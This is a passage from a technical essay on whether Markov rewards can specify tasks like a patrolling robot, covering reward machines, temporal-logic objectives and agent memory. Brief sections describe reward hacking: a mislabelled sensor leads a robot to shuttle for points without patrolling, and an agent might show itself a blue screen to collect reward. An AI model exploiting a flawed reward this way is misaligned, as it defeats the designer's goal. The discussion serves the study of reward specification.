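Bowling and colleagues recount that Silviu Pitis gave an early answer in 2019. He added further conditions to the original four and argued that the discount factor should be free to vary with the state and the action. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) found a simpler condition, memorylessness, which holds if the designer can compare two ways of continuing from the same state without considering how the agent got there. The goal can then be expressed with two numbers per step, a reward and a multiplier that scales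 all later rewards.

Preferences can be expressed as a plain sum of rewards, without the multiplier, only if they meet a stricter condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. An even stricter condition is that only the starting point and the end point matter. Chess meets this condition because the way a player wins is irrelevant, but gymnastics and patrolling do not, because what happens along the way matters.

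Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness with a closely related fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same step to the start of any two histories multiplies the gap between their values by that step's discount factor. For example, if two histories are worth 10 and 4, adding a step with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 makes them worth 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4.

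The condition has to apply to preferences, before anyone has assigned numbers, so Bowling and colleagues state it in terms of gambles. In this example, the designer must be indifferent between two of them:

- a 10/19 chance of the better history with the extra step, and a 9/19 chance of the worse one without it
- a 10/19 chance of the worse history with the extra step, and a 9/19 chance of the better one without it

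The first is worth (10 × 10 + 9 × 4)/19 and the second (10 × 4.6 + 9 × 10)/19, both of which equal 136/19, or about 7.16. Without discounting, the chances are even, and the designer must be indifferent to which of the two histories the extra step delays.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent preferences exactly when those preferences meet all five conditions. The reward's discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. They derive preferences over policies from preferences over histories by assuming that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. They also extend the result to a designer who judges the agent by her own observations.

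Suppose Alice watches the corridor robot and sees only a sequence of positions. She counts one point whenever it reaches an end having last touched the other end, and prefers gambles with more points on average. These preferences meet the first four conditions, because they come from expected utility. To test the fifth, compare the short sequences M, R and M, L with different positions in front:

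| Position in front | Points for M, R | Points for M, L | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | −1 |

No multiplier can turn a gap of 0 into a gap of 1. Giving the short sequences another value doesn't help, because multipliers between 0 and 1 can't make the same gap positive after L and negative after R. The preference for patrolling violates temporal γ-indifference and memorylessness only because the better continuation from M depends on what came before, so wanting a patrol isn't irrational.

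Applying the condition to the ring leads to the same conclusions as the direct arguments. If outcomes are sequences of positions, even the clockwise patrol violates the condition, because B is the better next post after A but D is the better one after C. If outcomes include the moves, the clockwise patrol satisfies the condition. The two-way task still violates it, because continuing clockwise from B is right if the robot arrived clockwise but wrong if it arrived counterclockwise. The theorem also implies that letting the discount factor vary from place to place would not fix any of these failures.

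### What the other conditions rule out

Bowling and colleagues use their conditions to sort other objections to the reward hypothesis. Alice's two-button task breaks the fifth condition. Abel and colleagues have another counterexample, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. That task instead breaks the assumption that two policies must count as equally good if they produce the same histories. Excluding such tasks matters little, since few designers care about behaviour that never happens.

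Risk aversion can also break the fifth condition. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores behaviour by the average total reward minus c times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. The second behaviour scores higher whenever c is greater than 2, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it. Like the corridor robot, it needs a memory, and adding the first reward to the state solves the problem.

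A constraint can make a designer's preferences violate independence and continuity. If she wants to maximise one expected total while keeping another above a fixed level, a gamble that misses the level may meet it when mixed with a safer alternative, and her order of preference can then reverse. More memory does not remove this conflict, because the constraint applies to an average over possible histories, not to each history separately.

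*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues against the remaining conditions. Completeness excludes goals with values that the designer cannot compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. Independence excludes some common attitudes to risk. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between two pairs of gambles violate independence. Bowling and colleagues respond to such evidence by distinguishing how people behave from how they would rationally state their goals. This is a fair answer to findings about human error, but it is less convincing if the designer stands by her choice after thinking it through.

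*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity assumption and identifies a simple condition under which the reward needs two numbers, with the first taking absolute priority. For example, a designer might want the guard to avoid injuring anyone, and to consider speed only when choosing between equally safe policies. Optimal policies keep many convenient properties in this setting that they lose under constraints. But the paper still assumes memoryless preferences, so adding more reward numbers does not help specify the corridor patrol.

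### Other ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They count one way as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can.

The result is only a partial order. Five of the methods can each express some task that the other four cannot:

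- reward machines, the small automata described earlier
- linear temporal logic, which states conditions on whole trajectories with words such as "always" and "eventually"
- limit-average reward, the average reward per step in the long run
- regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term for how the policy chooses its actions, such as how random it is
- a nonlinear function of the expected return

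Some methods can express every goal that the methods below them in the order can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. They advise practitioners to choose a method to suit the task.

Subramani and colleagues rank only memoryless policies, including random ones, because common learning algorithms work with these. Their comparison therefore leaves out the corridor patrol, which needs memory, and does not count whether a method can specify it.

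More expressive methods can also rate worse behaviour as highly as the patrol. In temporal logic, the designer can require that the robot always eventually visits L and always eventually visits R. The coin-flipping robot satisfies this with probability 1, so it ties with the patrol, although it takes twice as long on average to get from one end to the other. Under a limit-average reward, a robot that stays idle for its first thousand steps and then patrols perfectly does as well as one that is never idle. Discounting would penalise the idle time and, with a suitable reward, the coin-flipping robot's detours.

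### The case for Markov rewards

Defenders of Markov rewards have good answers to many of these results. One is that ease of computation matters as well as expressivity. Abel and Ho point out that much of the history of reward has more to do with what it makes easy to compute than with what it can express. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that work out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. An arbitrary score for whole histories doesn't allow this.

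Bowling and colleagues also question defining a task as a set of policies. If Alice can already list the acceptable policies, the agent has little left to do except follow one. They prefer to define goals over histories, without reference to any particular environment, and leave the agent to find out how to achieve them. This is a strong objection to treating the counterexamples of Abel and colleagues as a complete account of goals. It does not help with the corridor, because there the preference over histories itself breaks the fifth condition.

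The most important reply is that the designer can enlarge the state. Bowling and colleagues note that a 2022 follow-up by Abel and others removed the two-button counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise suggest adding information from the past to the state when preferences are not memoryless. The corridor needs only one extra state, and 12 rewards instead of 9.

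Some goals can require many more states. For example, a cautious agent that collects rewards over a long period may have to track its total so far, which could take a separate state for every possible total. Enlarging the state does not help at all with values that the designer cannot compare, constraints on averages, or modal tasks in unfamiliar buildings.

Whether the reward hypothesis is true therefore depends on the version. If the state is fixed and the reward must be Markov, it is false, as the corridor example proves. If the reward may depend on the whole history, it holds for every goal that meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, though perhaps only with a reward that nobody could compute or learn from. Most practical uses fall between these two, because the designer can add a limited amount of memory. The hypothesis then holds for patrols, which need only a short record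 of the past. The serious disagreement is about goals that break those four conditions, and it is partly about what counts as a rational goal, which theorems about rewards cannot settle.

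## Giving the reward a memory

In the corridor, the only fact missing from the state is which end the robot touched last. Identifying the missing facts is much harder in a building with forty rooms and a page of standing orders. The designer can't record everything, because the number of possible histories has no limit, so she needs a way to work out from the task which facts about the past matter.

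### Working out what to remember

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gave a procedure for this. The designer writes rewards as formulas in a logic of the past. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has "previously" (one step ago), "once" (at some time up to now), "always" (at every time up to now) and "since". The designer assigns each formula a number, and the agent receives that number at every step where the formula is true of its history so far. The formulas refer only to the past and present because an agent should earn rewards for what has happened, not for what may happen later.

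A designer has to word a history-dependent reward carefully. If a robot earns a point for delivering coffee whenever someone has asked for it in the past, then after a single request, every delivery earns a point. To reward only the first delivery, the designer has to add the condition that the robot has not delivered coffee since the request.

For the corridor, two formulas are enough, each worth one point:

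- The robot is at R, and one step ago it was true that it had not been at R since it was last at L.
- The robot is at L, and one step ago it was true that it had not been at L since it was last at R.

The procedure then works backwards. Whether the first formula is true now depends only on the robot's position and whether "not at R since L" was true one step ago. That depends only on the robot's position then and whether the same phrase was true a step earlier. The same pattern repeats at every earlier step, so the agent only has to store one fact for this formula and update it at each move. The second formula works the same way.

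Next, the procedure builds the enlarged state space. It begins at each possible starting position, follows every possible move, and attaches to each position the relevant facts that are true there. This produces only combinations of position and facts that some real history can reach. A last step merges combinations whose differences don't affect future rewards.

For a robot that starts at L, the result has six states. L and R each split into two, as M does, because the reward depends only on the state, and the robot should earn a point for arriving from the other end but not for staying there. A reward for moves needs only the four states described earlier.

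Bacchus and colleagues prove that the enlarged process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard methods can solve it. They also prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged process is optimal for the original problem. The robot doesn't need to store its history as it acts, because its last label and its new position determine the next label.

The number of labels needed depends on the formula. Suppose the agent earns a point whenever some event happened exactly n steps ago. It then has to remember whether the event happened at each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ labels. Ten steps take 1,024 labels and thirty take more than a billion, although each extra step adds only one word to the formula. Bacchus and colleagues reply that growth this large generally occurs only when the task depends on a lot of history. This is reasonable, but it means that the procedure can't keep the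 number of labels small for a task that needs a long memory.

### Reward machines

Most recent work has the designer write down the memory directly, as a small automaton. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this device, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, gave a cleaner definition. In its simple form, a reward machine consists of:

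- a finite set U of machine states, with a starting state u₀ and possibly some final states that end the task
- a function δᵤ that gives the next machine state, based on the current machine state and the events that have just occurred
- a function δᵣ that gives the reward, based on the same two things

A separate labelling function translates each step in the environment into events, such as "at L". In the general form, δᵣ assigns each machine state a Markov reward function instead of a single number, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.

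The corridor needs two machine states, one for each end the robot may have touched last. The machine starts in "last end L".

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last end L | at R | Last end R | 1 |
| Last end R | at L | Last end L | 1 |
| Either | anything else | no change | 0 |

The patrol earns its first point on its second move and another on every second move after that. Its return from L is

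0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81)

or about 4.74. No other behaviour does as well. The ends are two moves apart, so the robot can't earn its first point before its second move, its second point before its fourth move, and so on. The patrol earns every point at the earliest possible time. A robot that pauses or turns back between the ends gets its next point, and every later one, at least one move late, and discounting makes late points worth less. The patrol is therefore strictly optimal, which no Markov reward on the robot's position could achieve.

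| Behaviour, starting at L | Return from the machine |
|---|---|
| Patrol from end to end | 4.74 |
| Coin flip at M (expected) | 2.37 |
| To R, then back and forth between M and R | 0.9 |
| Back and forth between L and M | 0 |

Counting arrivals at each end gave the coin-flipping robot a higher score than the patrol on the end it served worse. The machine gives the robot exactly half the patrol's return, because it counts only arrivals from the opposite end.

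A machine also solves the two-way task on the ring. It needs three machine states, for "no move yet", "last move clockwise" and "last move counterclockwise". It gives 1 for the first move and for every later move in the same direction as the previous one, and 0 for staying or reversing. Circling in either direction earns a total of 10, and any behaviour that includes a pause or a reversal earns less.

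The robot has to consider the machine state when it chooses its actions. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that the reward may be non-Markovian for the environment alone but is Markovian for pairs of an environment state and a machine state. The theorem about memoryless policies applies to these pairs, so some optimal policy depends only on the robot's position and the machine state.

Reward machines can express every Markov reward with a single machine state. They can also express a history-based reward whenever a finite automaton can sort histories into the classes the reward depends on. They cannot count without limit, so no reward machine can check that the robot has visited both ends equally often over an endless patrol, although one can check that the two counts never differ by more than a fixed number.

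### Counting the memory

The number of machine states depends on what the designer means by a patrol, and the ring shows how quickly it can grow.

A machine with four states can reward visiting the posts in the order A, B, C, D. Each state records which post is due next. Toro Icarte and colleagues used such a machine in 2018, with a reward of 1 on reaching D. If A counts as already visited at the start, clockwise rounds of the ring are strictly optimal.

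This machine also handles the jammed door, which the rewards for moves could not. If the door between C and D jams, the quickest way to keep visiting A, B, C and D in order is to walk up and down the line D, A, B, C, as a sensible guard would. The same holds for the other three doors. The designer doesn't need to know which door is jammed, because she rewards visits and leaves the route to the robot.

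If the robot may visit the posts in any order, the machine has to record which ones it has visited in the current round. Four posts have 16 subsets, but the machine needs only 15 states, because it gives the reward and returns to the empty set once the robot has visited all four. With ten posts, a free order needs 1,023 states, compared with 10 for a fixed order. A free order also constrains the robot less. A robot that turns round after every completed tour of the ring earns as much reward as one that keeps circling, though it sometimes leaves a post unwatched for six moves instead of four.

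To penalise long absences, the machine needs a timer for each post. If each timer runs from 0 to 10, there are up to 11⁴ = 14,641 machine states. The earlier figure of 4,000 for timers on the ring excludes impossible combinations, since only the post where the robot stands can have its timer at 0.

Even so, timers need far fewer states than storing the recent past. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020) studied tasks with deadlines, such as visiting regions A and B every three minutes during a ten-minute mission. An earlier method stored the last τ positions, which requires m^τ states if there are m positions. They replaced this window with one flag per requirement, which works like a countdown to the deadline. On the ring, with a deadline of ten steps for each post, there are 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) windows of eleven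 positions, of which 236,196 are possible for a robot that moves at most one post at a time. Storing the current position and one flag per post requires at most 4 × 11⁴ = 58,564 states.

The flags are an exact record of what matters, but the learning objective is still an approximation. A mission succeeds only if the robot meets every deadline, so its score is a minimum over time, whereas Q-learning maximises a sum. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore approximate the minimum with a sum of exponentials, and a larger constant β makes the approximation closer. They prove that the resulting policy's chance of success is within log(T − τ + 2)/β of the best possible, where T is the length of the mission. In the ten-minute example with one step per minute, τ is 4, so with β at 100 the chance of success is at most about 0.02 below the best possible.

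### Learning to patrol with a reward machine

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to add the machine state to what the agent observes and run any standard algorithm. This makes no use of the designer's knowledge of how the machine works, which lets each step in the environment teach the agent about every machine state at once. Suppose the corridor robot moves from M to R after touching L. It earns a point, but it can also work out from the machine that the same move would have earned nothing if it had last touched R. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, CRM, adds these hypothetical experiences to the real ones. With a table of values, as in Q-learning, CRM still converges to an optimal policy.

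They tested it in 2020 on essentially the corridor patrol, but with a body that is harder to move. The agent controls the six joints of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and has to travel back and forth between two points, A and B, as often as possible in 1,000 time steps. It receives 1,000 points for each completed lap and a small penalty for using force. The robot's positions and speeds are continuous, so there are infinitely many environment states.

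Over 20 training runs, agents trained with CRM averaged about 9 laps by the end. Agents trained with a second method, which learned a separate skill for reaching each point, averaged about 6. They ran at full speed until they reached A or B and then overshot, because the skill for reaching a point did not include preparing to turn round. CRM agents learned to slow down before reaching the point. The standard algorithm, which was given the machine state but did not use the hypothetical experiences, did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

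Adding the machine state makes the reward specify the patrol correctly, but the agent may still have to complete a long sequence before it receives any reward. CRM helps because an agent that is trying to reach A and happens to reach B can still learn from it. In another task, where the agent had to run through a chain of checkpoints to a distant point, such accidents didn't help and CRM was unreliable. CRM also performs one update per machine state at every step, which takes little computation for the corridor's 2 machine states but a lot for 14,641.

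Lin and Zhang (2025) study probabilistic reward machines, in which the machine state and the reward can change at random. Suppose a terminal at each end of the corridor registers the guard with probability 0.8 per step. The best guard waits at R until the terminal registers it, then turns back. Its expected return from L is about 4.19 instead of 4.74. Pairs of a position and a machine state still form an ordinary Markov decision process, so the theory still applies. Lin and Zhang prove a bound on how much reward their algorithm loses while it learns. The bound grows with the number of positions and actions, but not with the number of machine states.

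### Goals about the whole future

A designer may prefer to state what the patrol should achieve and let software construct the machine. A common language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), one of the methods that Subramani and colleagues compared. It has operators such as "always" and "eventually", which the designer can combine. "Always eventually A" means that at every moment a visit to A still lies ahead, so the robot visits A infinitely often. The goal of visiting both A and B infinitely often is written "always eventually A, and always eventually B". The agent's objective is to maximize the probability that the formula is true.

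Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton on infinite sequences. The goals that such automata can express are called ω-regular, and they include some that LTL cannot express. For the corridor, with L and R in place of A and B, the two-state reward machine serves as the automaton. Its marked moves are the two that earn a point, and the robot meets the goal exactly when it makes marked moves infinitely often.

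Such goals depend only on what happens in the long run, but an agent learns from a finite amount of data. Suppose the robot can go from M to R through either of two doors, and one of them has a one-in-a-million chance of locking permanently behind the robot each time it is used. The robot meets the goal with probability 1 if it always uses the reliable door, but with probability 0 if it always uses the other, because it is certain to be locked in eventually. A thousand trials of each door would almost certainly show no difference. More trials would help if the designer knew how small the risk could be, but no number fixed in advance is enough for every possible risk.

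*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example, with two actions that may or may not lead out of a safe state. In technical terms, LTL goals are not PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. A PAC algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of steps that can be calculated beforehand. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards because the distant future hardly counts. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first hundred moves carries less than 0.003 per cent of the weight.

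The best policy for a discounted reward translated from the formula isn't always the best for the formula itself. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, recount that Sadigh and colleagues began this work by rewarding the automaton's marked moves, in the hope that the two policies would match. In a counterexample by Hahn and colleagues, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a dangling wire blocks the way between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going the long way round and retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which would open the shorter circuit, but the attempt has a one-in-five chance of disabling the robot.

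Suppose the robot on the ring gets 1 point at the end of each round, ignoring the time the repair takes. Without the repair, a round takes six moves and the return is 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9⁶), or about 1.26. After a successful repair, a round takes four moves, so attempting the repair has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.9³/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 1.70. This reward favours the repair as long as the robot's chance of surviving it is above 59 per cent, whereas the formula favours the detour, which is certain to keep the patrol going.

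A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't correct this. In the long run, the detour earns one point every six moves, or about 0.17 per move, and the gamble earns an average of 0.8 points every four moves, or 0.2 per move. The gamble earns more because it is faster, although the formula doesn't require speed. Later translations into discounted reward preserve the goal if their parameters are suitable, but the right values depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

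### Three repairs

One response is to put the discounting into the logic. In the discounted LTL that Alur and colleagues study, "eventually A" is worth λⁿ if the robot first reaches A at step n, where λ is a discount factor, so arriving sooner is better. "Always A" is worth 1 − λⁿ if A first fails at step n. They show that these goals are PAC learnable. If every operator has the same discount factor, a reward machine can capture the formula exactly. With different discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

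Discounting, however, changes what the formula means. Take "always eventually L, and always eventually R" in the corridor, with λ = 0.9. The score depends only on the worst wait for either end, with later waits counting for less. For the patrol from L, the worst is the three-step absence from L that begins at step 1. It lowers the score by 0.9 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 0.24, which leaves about 0.76, the best possible score. But a robot that patrols for 16 steps and then stands at L for ever gets the same score, because its endless absence from R begins at step 15 and would lower the score by only 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The two-state reward machine adds up a point for every crossing, so it gives a higher total to the robot that keeps patrolling.

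Hahn and colleagues keep the original formula and use the discounted reward only to choose between policies that satisfy it equally well. Their ω-regular reward machine is a reward machine with some moves marked. The agent must first maximise the probability of making marked moves infinitely often, and only then the discounted reward. In the office, the agent now takes the detour however much time the repair would save.

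To train an agent on this objective, they convert it into a two-phase problem. In the first phase, the agent collects the usual rewards and has a small chance at each step of entering the second, where those rewards stop. In the second phase, each marked move has some chance of ending the episode with a large bonus, so the agent does best by making sure that marked moves keep happening. If the bonus is large enough, it outweighs any gain from the first phase.

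In Hahn and colleagues' experiment with the office and the wire, the combined system of office and machine had 876 states. The agent trained with Q-learning for 350,000 episodes, which took 165 seconds. Its initial estimates were set high to encourage exploration, because it had to go a long way before finding a reward. The strategy it learned avoids the wire and is certain to patrol for ever, while the risky strategy would fail one time in five. Hahn and colleagues checked that the learned strategy's values matched those from an exact calculation, which was possible only because the environment is small and known to them. They don't report how often repeated training runs succeed.

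Hahn and colleagues show that when the formula has absolute priority, an optimal strategy may not exist. If a guard earns a point for every step it rests but must visit both ends infinitely often, it can always gain a little by resting one step longer before it starts patrolling. The guard still satisfies the formula after any finite delay, so the designer has to choose a reward that makes prompt patrolling worthwhile.

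The third repair replaces the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every ω-regular goal can be translated into an average-reward objective so that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of meeting the goal. The translation does not require knowing the transition probabilities.

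The paper's example of a task that needs a reward machine is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A Markov reward is not enough, because a car that makes its one visit and then idles for ever has the same long-run average reward as a car that idles from the start. One visit makes no difference to an average over infinitely many steps. A reward machine can distinguish the two cars because its state records whether the visit has happened.

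The simpler version of the translation requires the designer to know which moves are possible, but not how likely each outcome is. It identifies closed routines that satisfy the formula if the agent repeats them for ever, with one prescribed action for each combination of position and automaton state. The agent earns 1 at every step while it follows such a routine, and 0 from then on if it departs from it. Its long-run average is therefore 1 or 0, however long a round takes. In the office, the detour averages 1 and the attempted repair 0.8, so speed no longer distorts the choice.

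If the designer doesn't know which moves are possible, the machine must also record every transition the agent has seen, which makes it enormous. In this construction, an automaton with three states is enough for the corridor's formula. Combined with three cells, three moves and three conceivable next cells, those states give 81 conceivable transitions and 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, possible sets of them. The result is important as a proof that a translation exists, but it is hardly a practical way to build a patrol robot.

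It also doesn't remove the limit on finite data. The paper gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems, with the discount factor approaching 1 and the error shrinking. With probability 1, all its policies are optimal from some point on, but the designer can't tell when that point has been reached.

For most patrols, a two-state machine with a discounted reward seems the better choice. It is small, standard algorithms can learn from it with finite data, and it rewards a fast patrol more than a slow one. The heavier methods make more sense when avoiding a small chance of permanent failure matters more than speed, as with the wire.

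### Who tells the machine what has happened?

All these methods depend on the labels. In the toy corridor, "at R" is a fact about the robot's position. A real robot may have to infer from a camera image whether it is at R, and somebody has to write or train the program that does this.

A wrong label can do as much damage as a wrong reward, even when the machine itself contains no mistake. Suppose the sensor for R also responds when the robot is at M. The machine then counts every step from L to M as an arrival at the far end. A robot that shuttles between L and M earns a point on every move, for a return of 10, while a real patrol with a working sensor could earn at most 4.74. The robot will learn never to visit R.

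The objection is therefore partly right. A reward machine replaces judging a whole patrol with recognising a few events, which helps only if those events are easier to recognise than a good patrol. They clearly are when each gate on a perimeter has a card reader, but deciding whether "the guard has inspected the room properly" involves most of the original difficulty.

Researchers are working on both parts of this problem. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses the case where the agent's readings are unreliable. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) presents a way to infer the machine from sequences of raw states, so the designer doesn't have to define the events beforehand. Other methods infer an automaton from people's preferences between trajectories, or let the agent learn its own memory.

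The corridor shows why behaviour can reveal a machine. Suppose an observer notices that a competent guard at M always goes right if it last touched L and left if it last touched R. She can then rule out that it chooses at random. No single machine state can make this pattern strictly optimal, so the machine needs at least two, and the last end touched is enough to separate them. In general, a learner can look for the smallest machine that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

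But an observer can infer only the parts of a goal that affect what the agent does. On the open ring, a guard that walks clockwise may be following the four-state machine for visiting A, B, C and D in order, or a one-state machine that rewards clockwise moves. However long the observer watches, the rounds look the same. If the door between C and D jams, a guard following the four-state machine turns back to reach D the other way, while one rewarded for clockwise moves may stand at C and push against the door. The observer can tell the two goals apart only in a building where they require different behaviour.

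## What the policy must remember, and when it must act at random

A correct goal is not enough to produce a patrol. The two-state reward machine for the corridor specifies the task exactly, but if the designer uses it only to compute the reward, the robot still sees only its own position, and the best it can do at M is choose a direction at random. The best memoryless policy goes right 56 per cent of the time, because the robot starts at L, and its return is about 2.39, compared with 4.74 for the patrol. No judge, however careful, can close this gap while the policy has no memory.

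*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough moves to explore each of them once. Without memory, the agent has to choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. If it chooses each room with equal probability, it explores the same room twice in half of all runs. Its coverage is still even when averaged over many runs, so if the designer scores average visits, it gets the same score as an agent that remembers where it has been. But if the designer scores each run by how evenly that run covers the rooms, the agent with memory does better.

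Mutti and colleagues prove that for this kind of score there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses the history, while even the best memoryless policy can score lower. They also prove that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard.

### Four forms of memory

A finite-state controller has a memory variable that can take a fixed number of values. At each step, it uses the current position and memory value to choose a move and the next memory value. In the corridor, the controller needs two memory values at M and one at each end. If the policy has access to the state of a reward machine, it can use that state as the memory variable.

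A window stores the last few observations and drops older ones. In the corridor, the current and previous positions are enough as long as the robot keeps moving. If someone blocks its way and it waits at M for one step, both positions in the window are M, and the window no longer shows where the robot came from. A longer window only lets the robot wait longer before this information is lost, whereas a controller can keep its memory value indefinitely. According to *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2026), Kučera and Lamser proved in 2016 that guards with a finite automaton can protect targets better than guards with a window.

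A recurrent neural network computes each action from the latest observation and a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. The designer doesn't have to decide what those numbers record, but the network has to learn to store something useful in them during training, and people usually find the numbers hard to interpret.

A written record is the natural form of memory for agents built on language models. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, show how much the choice of record can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC AGI 3 scores* describes a similar comparison for an earlier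 model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model lost its earlier observations and actions when the set-up used a rolling window. Compaction let it keep more of what it had learned about each game, and it scored higher with fewer output tokens.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

The corridor robot can observe its exact position and needs memory only because its task depends on the past. An agent may also need memory because it can't see everything that currently matters. This limitation affects rewards as well as policies if the reward depends on what the agent observes.

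In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner imagines a reward function that takes an image from the agent's camera and returns the rating that a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. Even this reward fails to distinguish very different situations that produce the same image, and no single rating is right for all of them. A black image might mean that the lights are off or that something terrible has happened, and a scene of people dying might be real or a skilful fake.

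The designer could instead choose numbers that lead to good behaviour, whether or not they are fair ratings of the images. But then she has to know what the agent can do. A reward for blue pixels might make an agent look at blue objects or show itself a blue screen for ever. A commenter on the essay describes an agent that should gather all the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding it for having blue in view might work if it can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

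Turner concludes that whether a reward leads to good behaviour depends on the reward and the environment together. He also suspects that in the real world there may be no reward on single observations whose best policies produce good behaviour. This claim is stronger than saying such a reward is hard to find, and he argues for it informally but doesn't prove it.

A small change to the corridor makes the stronger claim true. Suppose the camera shows only whether the robot is at an end or in the middle, and both ends look the same. A robot that patrols the whole corridor and a robot that shuttles between L and M then both observe end, middle, end, middle and so on. Every reward on observations gives them the same return, even if it depends on all the observations so far. The designer can distinguish them only by making the reward depend on their moves as well, since the patrolling robot repeats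 right, right, left, left and the other alternates right and left. A robot with this camera can patrol if it remembers its last move, repeating that move at M and reversing it at an end.

Turner thinks his argument also applies to rewards on the last n observations, unless n is enormous, but that richer observations probably make the problem less severe. He says it doesn't apply to methods in which people grade whole trajectories, or in which the training signal depends on more than a reward for each observation. The problem also disappears, he says, if the agent observes the full state, because some Markov reward then makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. His theorem assumes a deterministic environment with finitely many states. The original corridor example shows that the "full state" has to include whatever makes the behaviour desirable, not just the robot's position.

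Turner has since withdrawn the essay's premise that a reward function specifies a goal, and now describes reward as a signal that shapes what an agent learns. This change matters for predicting what trained agents will do, but it does not affect which policies earn the highest return.

### Learning what to remember

If an agent knows how its environment works, it can summarise its history as a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state based on everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that is still learning doesn't have the model needed to calculate these probabilities. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019), the agent learns a reward machine from experience and uses the machine's state as its memory.

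In one of their examples, three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in the red or the blue room, and the agent earns 1 point for eating it. A machine with a single state can reproduce these rewards, but it is useless as a memory. A machine with four states can record everything relevant:

- there is no cookie
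- there is a cookie in the red or the blue room
- the cookie is in the red room
- the cookie is in the blue room

An agent that finds the red room empty after pressing the button can move to the last of these states without having seen the cookie.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as accurately as the entire history would. They prove that a perfect machine exists, given a suitable set of events for it to read, whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. An optimal policy that uses a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem.

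To find a machine, the agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps. A search then looks for the machine with at most ten states that best predicts which events can follow which. If the agent later observes an event that its machine ruled out, it searches again, and if it finds a better machine, it relearns its policy from scratch.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, in *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, compare this method with a window of the last ten observations and with three algorithms that use recurrent networks. In three small grid worlds, including the one with the cookie, agents with learned machines collected far more reward. The other methods made little progress, even after 5 million steps, although the graphs favour them by showing their best runs against the median of 30 runs for the new method. But the new method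 had an advantage too, because the designer had told it which events to look for, such as the colour of a room or the presence of a cookie. In a harder environment, finding those events in raw images may take most of the effort.

### An intruder who watches

So far, acting at random has been a poor substitute for memory, but it is useful in its own right when someone is trying to get past the guard.

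Suppose an intruder plans to attack one of the four posts of the ring. The intruder knows the guard's policy and can see where the guard is, but not where the guard will go next. The attack fails only if the guard reaches the post within two moves. The guard has just moved from A to B. If it always walks clockwise, its next two posts are C and D, so an attack on A is certain to succeed.

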